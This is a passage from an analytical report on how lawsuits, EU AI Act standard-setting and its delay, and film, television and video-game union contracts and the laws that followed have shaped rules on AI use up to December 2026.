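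In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she also kept the claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On 10 November Workday asked her to break up the group and refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes, calling itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue. Its main arguments are that two companies built the three features in dispute, that each customer configures them differently, and that no evidence shows the AI scored these applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

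If Lin agrees, each of the 15,000 would have to sue alone, and few would find it worth the cost. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Mills also reports that since October a Connecticut law has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. That provision covers employers, whereas Mobley is suing a vendor, so the resemblance is weak evidence that his case inspired it.

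### What courts can and cannot reach

Mobley's case best supports the complaint that courts are too slow for AI. At the March hearing, four years after he sued, the parties will still be arguing over who may sue together. But Bartz settled in about thirteen months and the Dutch groups won in about two years, while the EU took more than three years to adopt the AI Act. California passed SB 243 in less than nine months, which shows that legislators can move faster than courts when they want to. Courts matter more where legislators don't act.

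Lawsuits are also limited because damages compensate people for past harm, and the product may have changed completely before a jury sees the evidence. Adam Raine used GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, the month the court paused his parents' case. Judges can order a company to change its future conduct, as the Raines have asked the court to do, but they are badly placed to write testing rules for models that don't exist yet.

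The hardest limit on lawsuits is that the plaintiff needs standing, which in the United States means having suffered, or being about to suffer, a concrete injury. No one can sue over a catastrophe that might happen in ten years. Even people who have been wronged may not qualify. Anthropic pirated more than seven million copies, but the settlement covers about 482,000 works, partly because many copies were duplicates and some authors had not registered their copyright in time. Job applicants often can't tell whether software ever scored them, which is now one of Workday's arguments against them. Dutch law allows associations to sue in the public interest, which is how SyRI came before a judge without anyone having to prove that it had flagged them.

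Defenders of litigation reply that courts reach companies and conduct that no AI statute covers, which is true of nearly every case here. No state had a companion chatbot law when Garcia sued, and Character Technologies is too small to count as a large developer under SB 53. California officials decided that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack, but the October suit by Iowa's attorney general included a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Payments can also be larger. Anthropic paid 1,500 times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53.

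Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, gives plaintiffs access to companies' internal information, which few statutes do. It revealed details of Anthropic's pirated libraries, and in 2025 Judge Lin ordered Workday to identify customers that had switched on certain AI features. The lawyers in the ChatGPT cases expect to go through terabytes of stored data. Much of this material stays under court seal, though, and a settlement can end discovery before the public learns anything. Garcia's case was settled with the companies' internal records largely unseen. Families who settle are doing what is best for them, which may differ from what a campaigner for a general rule would have chosen.

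### Stages reached by December 2026

| Group | Outcome | Furthest stage reached | Strength of attribution to lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot harm | Safeguards at Character.AI and OpenAI | Conduct changed, by the companies' own choice | Strong for the timing, moderate for the ban on open-ended chats for minors |
| Chatbot harm | California's SB 243 | In force | Strong for Garcia's part in its origin, moderate for Raine's part in keeping ChatGPT within its reach |
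| Chatbot harm | Adam's Law, SB 1119 | Passed by both chambers | Strong for the Raine family's part, shared with the authors of earlier bills |
| Copyright | Anthropic's settlement | Approved by the court, with no rule for other developers | Strong for the payment, weak for how Anthropic now obtains books |
| Copyright | Licences for AI music services | Conduct changed | Strong in music, weak to moderate for news and books |
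| Automated decisions | End of SyRI | Enforced, and the government stopped using it | Strong |
| Automated decisions | Liability of hiring software vendors | One trial judge's ruling, with the case still undecided | Strong for the ruling, with no public evidence of changed software |

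## Standards bodies and the delay of the EU AI Act

An American court may take years to decide whether Workday's hiring software screened Derek Mobley out unfairly. The AI Act requires the makers of such software to examine their data for bias and reduce any remaining risk to an acceptable level before they sell it. Legislators left private bodies to decide, in technical standards, how to measure bias and what level of risk is acceptable.

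The theory of change for this route is that whoever writes the standard writes the working rule. It has four premises.

1. Companies follow the standard, and authorities accept it as evidence of compliance.
2. The committee has real choices to make, so different members would write a different standard.
3. Its choices survive the later votes and official checks.
4. The standard is ready when the law begins to apply.

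In the EU the fourth premise failed, and that has affected the AI Act more than anything in the standards themselves.

### How a standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU legislators have written only the essential requirements for many products and left the technical detail to European standards bodies. The process for the AI Act has seven steps.

1. The European Commission sends a request that lists the subjects it wants covered. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR.
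2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standard. Experts write the text in working groups, and national delegations take the main decisions.
3. National standards bodies open the draft to public enquiry, when anyone in their country can comment.
4. The national bodies vote on the final text.
5. Commission officials check that the text covers the Act's requirements and that its tests are clear enough to repeat.
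6. If they approve it, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
7. Systems that follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity with the parts of the Act it covers.

According to the European Commission, its officials attend JTC 21 as observers and are not allowed to dictate the technical content. But the Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and it can withdraw a citation if the European Parliament or a national government objects.

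Companies don't have to follow harmonised standards, but most will probably want to. Most makers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so a method that authorities already accept is attractive. Makers of biometric systems have a further incentive, because they need an outside assessor unless they apply harmonised standards in full. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, wrote in a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that following the standard can in practice be the only way to show compliance. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

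### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* identified 143 apparent members by searching the web, mainly LinkedIn.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list. The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. People who advertise their membership may also differ from those who don't.

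The Commission told the Ombudsman that, in a survey by the committee's own group on inclusiveness, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This may be compatible with the Observatory's count, because many consultants may have described themselves as independents in the survey. If the 24 consultants on the Observatory's list were not counted as business, companies would make up only 38% of it. The dispute would then be about whom the consultants work for, and they don't have to declare their clients.

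Headcounts also don't show who holds the votes. Only national delegations vote, and a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. The Observatory reported that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three delegations. Two of the 89 members of the British committee on AI came from civil society. One expert described a meeting in which people from seven countries made the same point and all turned out to have the same line manager.

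The EU recognises four organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses in standards work. They can join the drafting but can't vote. The EU gives the consumer organisation, ANEC, an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on all standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000. ETUC's representative told the Observatory that just collecting comments while attending the meetings was a full-time job.

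### Changes that delegates won

The best-documented fight was over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation should manage its AI work. An expert who sat on both the international committee and the European one, JTC 21, said that large American technology companies pushed to use the standard to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international text was also the editor of the European one.

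Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's processes, while the Act regulates products. They also objected to the international definition of risk, which would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profits. The two sides eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and replacing the rest. The Commission separately concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable because it deals with risks to the organisation rather than the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that the Act covers.

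The companies therefore lost their main request, despite their numbers on the committee. The Commission's power to refuse to cite a standard probably explains this better than the committee's membership does, since a standard that the Commission will not cite gives companies no presumption of conformity. The people who write a standard can set the working rule only within the limits of what the Commission will accept.

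Within those limits, companies had an advantage because they had written much of the starting material. In late 2024 more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled international ones. Company employees had edited six of the seven international standards for which the Observatory could find an editor.

Changes won by consumer or union delegates are much harder to document, and the evidence below shows only access and effort. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to the quality management standard from the beginning and arguing for clear requirements, but does not name a clause that ANEC changed. ETUC leads the committee's group on inclusiveness, which has proposed ways to widen participation. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group for the risk management and quality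 management standards. Civil society experts told the Observatory that they were making a positive difference.

Confidentiality may be hiding successful attempts to influence standards. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents inside the committee, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else took part. An outsider can compare OpenAI's 2022 white paper with the final AI Act, but can't compare ANEC's comments with successive drafts of a standard. Process tracing is therefore likely to understate everyone's influence on standards, including that of companies.

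### Three years of drafting

The Commission sent its first request for standards in May 2023, seven months before negotiators agreed on the Act. JTC 21 therefore started work on a law whose text could still change, and the Commission had to issue an amended request in 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| February 2025 | Officials review all the drafts and find problems with their detail, structure and scope |
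| 30 April 2025 | JTC 21 misses the original deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt a fast-track |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk rules |
| 22 January 2026 | The public enquiry on EN 18286, the quality management standard, closes |
| June and July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve and adopt EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | The postponement enters into force |
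| 2 August 2026 | Original start date for most high-risk rules |
| 14 October 2026 | The citation of EN 18286 takes effect |

ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission officials at the committee's November 2025 meeting blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. It also reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for the meeting, and that the risk management group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. The cybersecurity group was redrafting its text because the Commission had found that it did not yet qualify for citation, and the datasets group was asking for more contributions.

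Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies were slowing the work on purpose, to keep standard-setting at the international level. The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of the quality management work by more than a year. But the committee finished the quality management standard first, so the dispute can't explain why the others took even longer. A shortage of experts and the need for consensus among so many people are enough to explain the slow pace, though some deliberate obstruction is still possible.

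CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the October 2025 fast-track. The two bodies asked JTC 21 to hand six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the work. The group would finish each draft and send it to the relevant working group "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC wanted the standards available by the end of 2026.

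This shortcut is worst for groups that have no vote, because comments are their main way of changing a text. If ANEC spots a serious flaw during the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC can now publish the standard without fixing it. A small drafting group also gives more power to whoever can spare an experienced expert at short notice, usually a large company. CEN and CENELEC responded to such worries in advance, calling the measure exceptional and temporary, saying they had consulted the four recognised organisations, and pointing out that the enquiry stays open to everyone. The Commission supported the fast-track.

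EN 18286 is the first standard published for the Act. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, it covers Article 17, which requires makers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. This means having documented procedures for governing, developing and maintaining an AI system throughout its life.

The Commission has now cited the standard. It announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the legal effect to 14 October, ten weeks after the high-risk rules would have begun to apply under the original timetable. Even then, companies would have had a harmonised standard for only one of their duties, and none for risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy or cybersecurity.

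### Why the high-risk rules were postponed

The 2026 amending regulation, the same one that banned nudification systems, postponed the high-risk rules.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

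The delay will also have effects after 2027. A company that has sold even one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. An employer could therefore buy hiring software in 2029 that has never had to meet the high-risk rules.

According to the regulation's preamble, the European Union postponed the date mainly because the standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

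The standards were late, but the EU could have applied the duties without them because harmonised standards are optional. The Act also lets the European Commission write its own substitutes, called common specifications, if standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026, after it had proposed the postponement, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any at that stage and might issue guidance instead.

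Companies also asked for a delay. In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, sent the Commission an open letter requesting a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause the next day, yet the Commission proposed one in November. The companies look influential if judged by the timing and by how much of their request they got. For most high-risk systems, they got 16 of the 24 months they had asked for.

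But the companies had also asked for a pause in the rules for general-purpose AI models, which they did not get. Those rules applied on schedule from August 2025, three weeks after the Code of Practice came out. The EU delayed the high-risk rules, for which companies had no standards to follow, but not the model rules, for which they had the Code. This suggests that the missing standards mattered. The comparison is imperfect, because the model rules mainly affect a few American companies, while the high-risk rules affect thousands of European ones. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, had already said in June 2025, before the letter, that she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were not ready.

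The other rival explanation is the EU's wider effort to simplify its laws. In April 2025 the EU postponed sustainability reporting for many companies by two years, although the main reporting standards already existed. Two months earlier, the Commission had announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The 2026 regulation also loosened the Act in ways unrelated to late standards. It weakened the duty to train staff in AI, cut the information that companies must register about some systems, extended small firms' privileges to somewhat larger ones, and moved most AI in machinery out of the Act's direct reach.

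This evidence suggests that the EU would probably have loosened the Act in 2026 even if JTC 21 had finished on time, but that it would have been less likely to postpone the high-risk rules for 16 months. If all the standards had been ready, companies could have argued only that the rules were too burdensome, and national governments and MEPs who supported the Act would have found that argument easier to reject.

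The Commission's original proposal would have given the committee even more control over when the high-risk rules took effect. The rules would have applied only after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Anyone who wanted more time would have had a reason to work slowly. The Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed instead, which removes that incentive unless companies expect another postponement.

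### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission was letting private bodies write rules with legal effect behind closed doors. It asked the Commission to disclose who employs the experts, make consultants name their clients, publish the minutes and require a balanced membership, much as the Commission does for its own expert groups. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September and asked the Commission thirteen questions.

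In its reply, the Commission conceded that it did not know whom the experts worked for. Its officials can use the committee's online platform, but the platform shows only which national body appointed each person. The Commission argued that drafts do not become part of EU law until it cites them, so the public has no right to see them, and that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also refused to apply the rules for expert groups to JTC 21. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which the Commission said would shut out the AI companies whose expertise JTC 21 needs.

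Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she called for a meeting about what the Commission could legally require of the standards bodies. In her decision of 25 November, recorded in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly and is working to involve civil society. She also suggested ways for the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

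The Observatory has won a recommendation but no policy outcome, because an Ombudsman cannot order an institution to act. Two days after the decision, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced it as a request to the Commission. The inquiry brought out useful facts, including how the Commission reviews drafts and how little it knows about the drafters, but by then the Commission had already cited the first standard.

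### Voluntary standards in American state law

American state legislators have used standards differently. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, free to read and has no pass mark. It groups the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

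As adopted in 2024, Colorado's AI law gave a defence to companies that discover and correct their own violations, if they can prove that they follow NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Legislators later postponed the law. Texas adopted a similar defence in 2025, in a law that took effect in January 2026. The Texas defence protects a company that finds a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guide to generative AI.

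These defences were not delayed by drafting, because legislators named existing documents and accepted whatever they contained. Colorado treated ISO/IEC 42001 as good evidence of responsible conduct, while the European Commission found it unfit for the AI Act. Companies can follow NIST's framework in many ways, so courts may struggle to decide whether a company has followed it.

The state laws support the theory that whoever writes the standard sets the rule in practice. Colorado's law refers to the latest version of NIST's framework, so NIST, a federal agency, can change the terms of a defence under state law without a vote by state legislators. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. Such a revision could matter in Colorado because its law is about algorithmic discrimination.

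Congress asked NIST for a voluntary framework, and NIST's staff did not write it to give companies a legal defence. State legislators later gave the framework legal force, probably because it was ready and companies already knew it.

### Stages reached by December 2026

| Case | Furthest stage reached | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | In force as a cited standard, though the duty it supports applies only from December 2027 | Strong for the Commission's part in keeping ISO/IEC 42001 from taking its place, weak for changes won by consumer or union delegates |
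| Postponement of the high-risk rules | In force | Strong for late standards as the justification, moderate for them as a cause alongside industry pressure and the simplification drive, weak for deliberate delay by companies |
| Ombudsman's inquiry | Closed with suggestions and no change of rule | Strong for the Observatory's part in starting it |
| NIST's framework as a legal defence | In force in Texas, adopted and then postponed in Colorado | Strong for the content of the defence, with no public evidence of changed conduct |

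## Strikes, union contracts and the laws that followed

Trade union delegates on the EU's AI standards committee can comment on drafts but can't vote. American film and television unions have more leverage over their employers because they can strike. The theory behind this route is that employers accept contract terms on AI to end or avoid the financial losses of a strike. The terms then reach people outside the union when legislators copy them into statutes or other companies adopt them.

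Each step can fail. A studio with a stock of finished films may hardly notice a strike for months. It may settle by raising pay without conceding anything on AI. The terms may never spread beyond the employers who signed them.

### The writers' strike of 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of film and television writers, bargains every few years with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the large studios and streaming services. Their contract expired on 1 May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The guild had proposed barring studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts, using AI text as source material, and training AI on writers' work (WGA 2023). The studios rejected all three proposals and offered annual meetings about advances in technology. The writers began a strike on 2 May that lasted 148 days, according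 to the law firm DLA Piper (2023).

The strike took a while to hurt the studios. Warner Bros. Discovery reported that it spent roughly $100 million less than usual in the second quarter because so little was in production. In September it warned investors that the strikes would cut its 2023 earnings by $300 million to $500 million. By then actors had also walked out, so the studios could no longer film the scripts they already had.

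Before that warning, on 11 August, more than three months into the strike, the studios made an offer with what AMPTP (2023) called "unprecedented terms" on generative AI. The offer already contained the central rule of the final contract, that AI text would not count as a writer's work, and it required studios to tell writers when they gave them such text. According to a timeline from AMPTP (2023), the guild explained a revised AI proposal on 16 August and the studios responded the next day. The two sides reached a deal on 24 September.

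| Guild's opening proposal, May 2023 | Final terms, September 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI can't write or rewrite scripts | Studios may use AI, but AI is not a writer and its text is not literary material |
| AI text can't serve as source material | Studios may give writers AI text if they disclose it, but unpublished AI text doesn't affect a writer's pay or credit |
| No training of AI on writers' scripts | No restriction, though the guild reserves the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids it |

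"Literary material" is the contract's term for the outlines, scripts and other writing that earn a writer pay and screen credit. Suppose a studio has a chatbot draft a screenplay and hires a writer to improve it. A rewrite normally pays less than a first draft, and the first writer has a strong claim to the credit, which brings further payments when the film is reused. Under the 2023 terms, the studio must treat the person it hired as the first writer, so it saves little by starting with the chatbot. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a writer may use AI with the company's consent, but the company can't require writers to use it.

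The guild therefore gave up its ban and got a rule that removes much of the incentive to do what the ban would have prohibited. Grindley argues in *A Pyrrhic Victory?* that terms meant to curtail AI end up assuming that studios will use it. That is true, and the terms also do nothing for writers whom studios never hire. The minimum staffing rules that the guild won in the same contract probably protect more jobs than the AI clauses.

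There is good evidence that the strike caused the change, since the same employers went from offering annual meetings to accepting binding rules in a little over three months. The best rival explanation is copyright. The US Copyright Office had announced in March 2023 that it would not register work made entirely by AI, which gave studios their own reason to keep a human writer on every script. But they already had that reason in May, when they rejected the union's proposals.

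Without striking, the Directors Guild won a clause in June 2023 confirming that AI is not a person and can't replace its members' duties. But writers were picketing the studios' offices at the time, and the studios badly wanted to keep a second union from joining the strike.

### The actors' strike

SAG-AFTRA, the union of actors, stunt performers, extras and broadcasters, began a 118-day strike against the same companies on 14 July 2023. Its main AI concerns were digital replicas (computer-generated likenesses or voices of real performers) and synthetic performers (AI-generated characters that don't resemble any identifiable performer).

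In *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023), SAG-AFTRA accused the studios of wanting to scan extras for half a day's pay and then use the scans for any purpose forever. The AMPTP called this false and said its offer allowed a studio to use an extra's replica only in the film for which it had hired that person, and required consent for any other use. The written proposals were private, so outsiders could not check these claims. If the AMPTP was right, studios had accepted the principle of consent before the strike, and the strike mostly improved the details.

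SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) summarises the final terms.

| What the studio wants to use | What it had to do under the 2023 contract |
|---|---|
| A replica made with the performer's participation, in the same film | Give 48 hours' notice before making it, get signed consent to a "reasonably specific" use, and pay for the days the performer would have worked |
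| The same replica in another film | Get new consent and pay at least the minimum daily rate |
| A replica made from other material, without employing the performer | Get consent and negotiate a fee, with no minimum |
| A synthetic performer in a human role | Notify the union and let it bargain over payment, "if any" |

Suppose an actor earns $1,500 a day and the studio uses a replica for scenes that would have taken three days to film. The studio owes $4,500, plus later payments for reuse, so skipping the shoot saves it money on the crew and the location but not on the actor's wages.

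The consent rules have several exceptions. A studio needs no consent for routine editing such as colour, timing and noise reduction, or if the scene stays substantially as the performer recorded it. Satire and docudramas are exempt as far as the First Amendment protects them. A studio can refuse to hire anyone who declines a replica, as SAG-AFTRA admitted in its answers to members. Extras may lose the job if they refuse, since they can't insist on their terms as stars can.

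The rule on synthetic performers was the weakest. The union could bargain over payment but could not stop a studio from using one, and an arbitrator could award only money. SAG-AFTRA members ratified the contract in December 2023 by 78% to 22%, on a turnout of 38%. Some opponents objected specifically to the AI terms.

### Training data

Neither union won any control over training. The studios agreed only to meet SAG-AFTRA regularly and discuss payment, again "if any", for using performances to train systems that generate synthetic performers. The writers kept their existing legal arguments about training but gained no new rights.

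Studios had reasons to resist limits on AI training that they didn't have for limits on replicas. They own the copyright in most scripts and films, so a ban would have restricted how they used their own property, possibly just before it became valuable. Nobody knew whether AI developers needed permission to train on copyrighted work. SAG-AFTRA told members that the union could return to the subject if the courts and the Copyright Office found that training requires consent.

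Both unions have since turned to other routes. In December 2024 the WGA wrote to the heads of seven studios and streaming companies, asking them to act against developers who trained on writers' work. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney six months later, but they were protecting their own characters and had good reason to sue anyway. In October 2026 the two unions filed a brief supporting The New York Times in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft. They now depend largely on authors' and publishers' copyright suits to establish a rule on AI training.

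### The video game strike

Video game performers work under a separate contract. They struck on 26 July 2024 and returned on 11 June 2025, when the union suspended the strike so that members could vote on a deal. *Screen Actors Guild Reaches Tentative Deal With Video Game Firms* (Kim, 2025) reports that the strike was about AI. When it began, a spokeswoman for the companies said they had agreed on 24 of the union's 25 proposals. The remaining dispute was largely over which performers the AI terms would cover. The union wanted full protection for performers whose recorded movements are used for characters that look nothing like them.

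SAG-AFTRA's strike against game companies is the clearest test of whether a strike can win AI terms, because pay was mostly settled before it began. GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* (2025) reports that 95.04% of voters approved a contract requiring consent and disclosure for digital replicas. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, which stops companies from using their replicas to generate new material.

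Without that clause, replicas could undermine strikes as a route to influence. A strike puts pressure on an employer only if the employer can't get the work done another way, and an employer with good replicas of its cast could carry on without the actors.

The strike still lasted nearly three times as long as the film actors' strike. Companies could turn to non-union performers and to studios abroad, and many roles in games had never been union jobs. Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (2025) lists Activision, Electronic Arts and Disney among the companies that sign the contract. Smaller producers agreed sooner. According to SAG-AFTRA, eighty games had accepted the union's AI terms by early September 2024. This shows that some producers could afford the terms, but it is little evidence of whether the large companies, whose consent the strike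 aimed to win, would accept them.

### The contracts of 2026

In 2026 the film and television writers' and actors' unions both renewed their contracts without striking. The writers reached a deal on 4 April after about three weeks of talks, which Fortune (2026) called a surprise, and approved it on 24 April. The actors agreed terms on 2 May, and their vote closed on 4 June. According to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), 91.42% of voters approved the contract. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, put turnout at about 19%, so about 17% of eligible members voted yes, compared with about 30% in 2023. However, people have less reason to vote when they expect the contract to pass.

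Writers gained only one new AI term. The full agreement, WGA (2026), requires a studio to give the guild written notice if it licenses scripts for AI training, and to discuss the licence on request, including any payment to writers. This applies only if an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and uses the scripts to train a public, commercially available system. A studio that trains its own model does not have to give notice under this clause. The clause also seems not to cover a custom model for a studio's private use, such as the one Lionsgate commissioned from the AI company Runway in 2024.

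The guild had instead focused on its health fund, which was short of money. WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that negotiators accepted a four-year term, rather than the usual three, to get larger contributions from the companies. The studios are due to pay an additional $280 million into the fund. A strike threat can win only limited concessions, and a union facing a health fund crisis will put that fund first.

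Actors won considerably more on AI. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) allows a comparison with the 2023 contract.

| Subject | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan | Not expressly covered by the rules for replicas made on the job | Same protections as a scanned replica |
| Replica that the producer did not create | Fee open to negotiation | At least the minimum daily rate, plus payments for reuse |
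| Replica used to dub a performance into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Replica used during a strike | No express ban | Banned where the studio needs consent and the performer could refuse to work |
| Synthetic performer in a human role | Notice and bargaining | Also a test of "significant additional value", with potentially larger damages |
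| Licences for AI training | General meetings about payment | Written notice of a licence and a discussion on request |

The ban on using replicas during a strike resembles the clause that game performers had won the year before, so their strike seems to have helped other union members.

Many people in the industry had expected the actors to ask for a "Tilly Tax", which would have required a producer using a synthetic performer to pay the union as much as a human would have earned. It was named after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" whose creator began promoting her in 2025. Two studio sources quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* called the tax a nonstarter because studios had not yet used synthetic performers.

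The two sides settled on a test instead. Producers stated that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must also show that it offers more than a replica of a real actor, for which the actor must consent and be paid. If the union disagrees, it can go to arbitration and seek more than the wages a human would have earned. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects that uncertainty and a process that takes about a month to deter producers. They may, but the effect could weaken once an arbitrator interprets the phrase in producers' favor.

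The union had already won a version of the tax in advertising, through a 2025 commercials contract that it also reached without a strike. Under that contract, a producer who uses a synthetic performer alongside at least one human lead must pay 1.5 times the usual session fee, plus pension and health contributions, according to DLA Piper (2025). SAG-AFTRA says the contract also contains the union's first restrictions on using performers' work to train AI. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026) reports that in October 2026 members working in television animation also approved a contract with stronger AI protections.

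These contracts show that a union can win AI terms without striking, but the 2026 terms still owe something to the strikes of 2023, which followed the studios' last refusal. Two other things helped. The studios had by then accepted the principle of AI terms, and they wanted a four-year contract for the sake of stability, which SAG-AFTRA says it agreed to only once they had made the extra year worthwhile.

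### Whether anyone enforces the terms

A union enforces a contract by filing a grievance and, if the employer won't settle, taking it to a private arbitrator. As of early December 2026, neither the WGA nor SAG-AFTRA appears to have announced an arbitrator's ruling on the AI clauses in its film and television contract. The WGA's public list of its AI work, updated on 13 November, consists of letters, court briefs and endorsements of bills. Because the list covers policy work, it might omit grievances, which employers often settle in private. Studios may also be complying, or breaking the rules in ways that writers can't detect. A writer who isn't told that a draft was written by AI has no easy way to prove that it was.

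The guild uses its right to information. In the guild's magazine, Henerson (2026) describes AI meetings with every major studio. The companies can require confidentiality, so members learn little of what the companies say.

The best-known dispute involving a performer's voice began in May 2025, when Epic Games put an AI version of Darth Vader into the game *Fortnite*, using the voice of the late James Earl Jones with his family's permission. SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes between unions and employers. The union complained that an Epic subsidiary had replaced the work of union performers without bargaining, though it did not object to the replica itself. The family's consent did not address that complaint, because the people who lost work were the actors who might have imitated Jones.

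Journalists have won the clearest ruling. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the AI terms in its union contract by publishing AI-generated live summaries of political events and launching an AI report-writing tool without adequate human oversight, and without giving the union the required notice and chance to bargain. The union enforced these terms without having recently gone on strike. The contract's wording probably helped, because an arbitrator can decide whether a company gave notice much more easily than whether a synthetic actor adds "significant" value.

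### From contracts to statutes

California's legislators wrote much of the actors' deal on replicas into law within a year. AB 2602, which SAG-AFTRA sponsored, has applied since January 2025. It makes a contract clause unenforceable if three things are true at once:

- the clause lets a company use a digital replica in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person;
- it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses;
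- neither a lawyer nor a union with a contract covering replicas represented the person.

An extra who signs away "all uses, in any medium, forever" without a lawyer or union can now ignore that clause. The Act protects performers from deals they didn't understand, but a performer with a lawyer can still agree to the same clause, even if it is a bad deal.

Strong evidence links the law to the 2023 contract. The phrase "reasonably specific description" comes almost word for word from the contract. Legislators introduced the bill about three months after the strike ended, and its exception for union contracts shows that the drafters had them in mind. Governor Newsom signed the bill at the union's headquarters in Los Angeles.

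Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1836 alongside AB 2602. AB 1836 requires consent from a dead performer's heirs or other rights holders before anyone uses a digital replica of the performer in a film, show or recording, and sets minimum damages of $10,000. SAG-AFTRA backed both bills, but AB 1836 also extended a California law that had protected dead celebrities' likenesses since the 1980s.

New York and Illinois adopted laws much like AB 2602 in 2024. In December 2025, New York also passed a law requiring advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, which took effect in June 2026. It defines them as characters "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer", the same wording as the 2023 contract between the actors' union and the studios. The definition now also binds advertisers that were not party to that contract.

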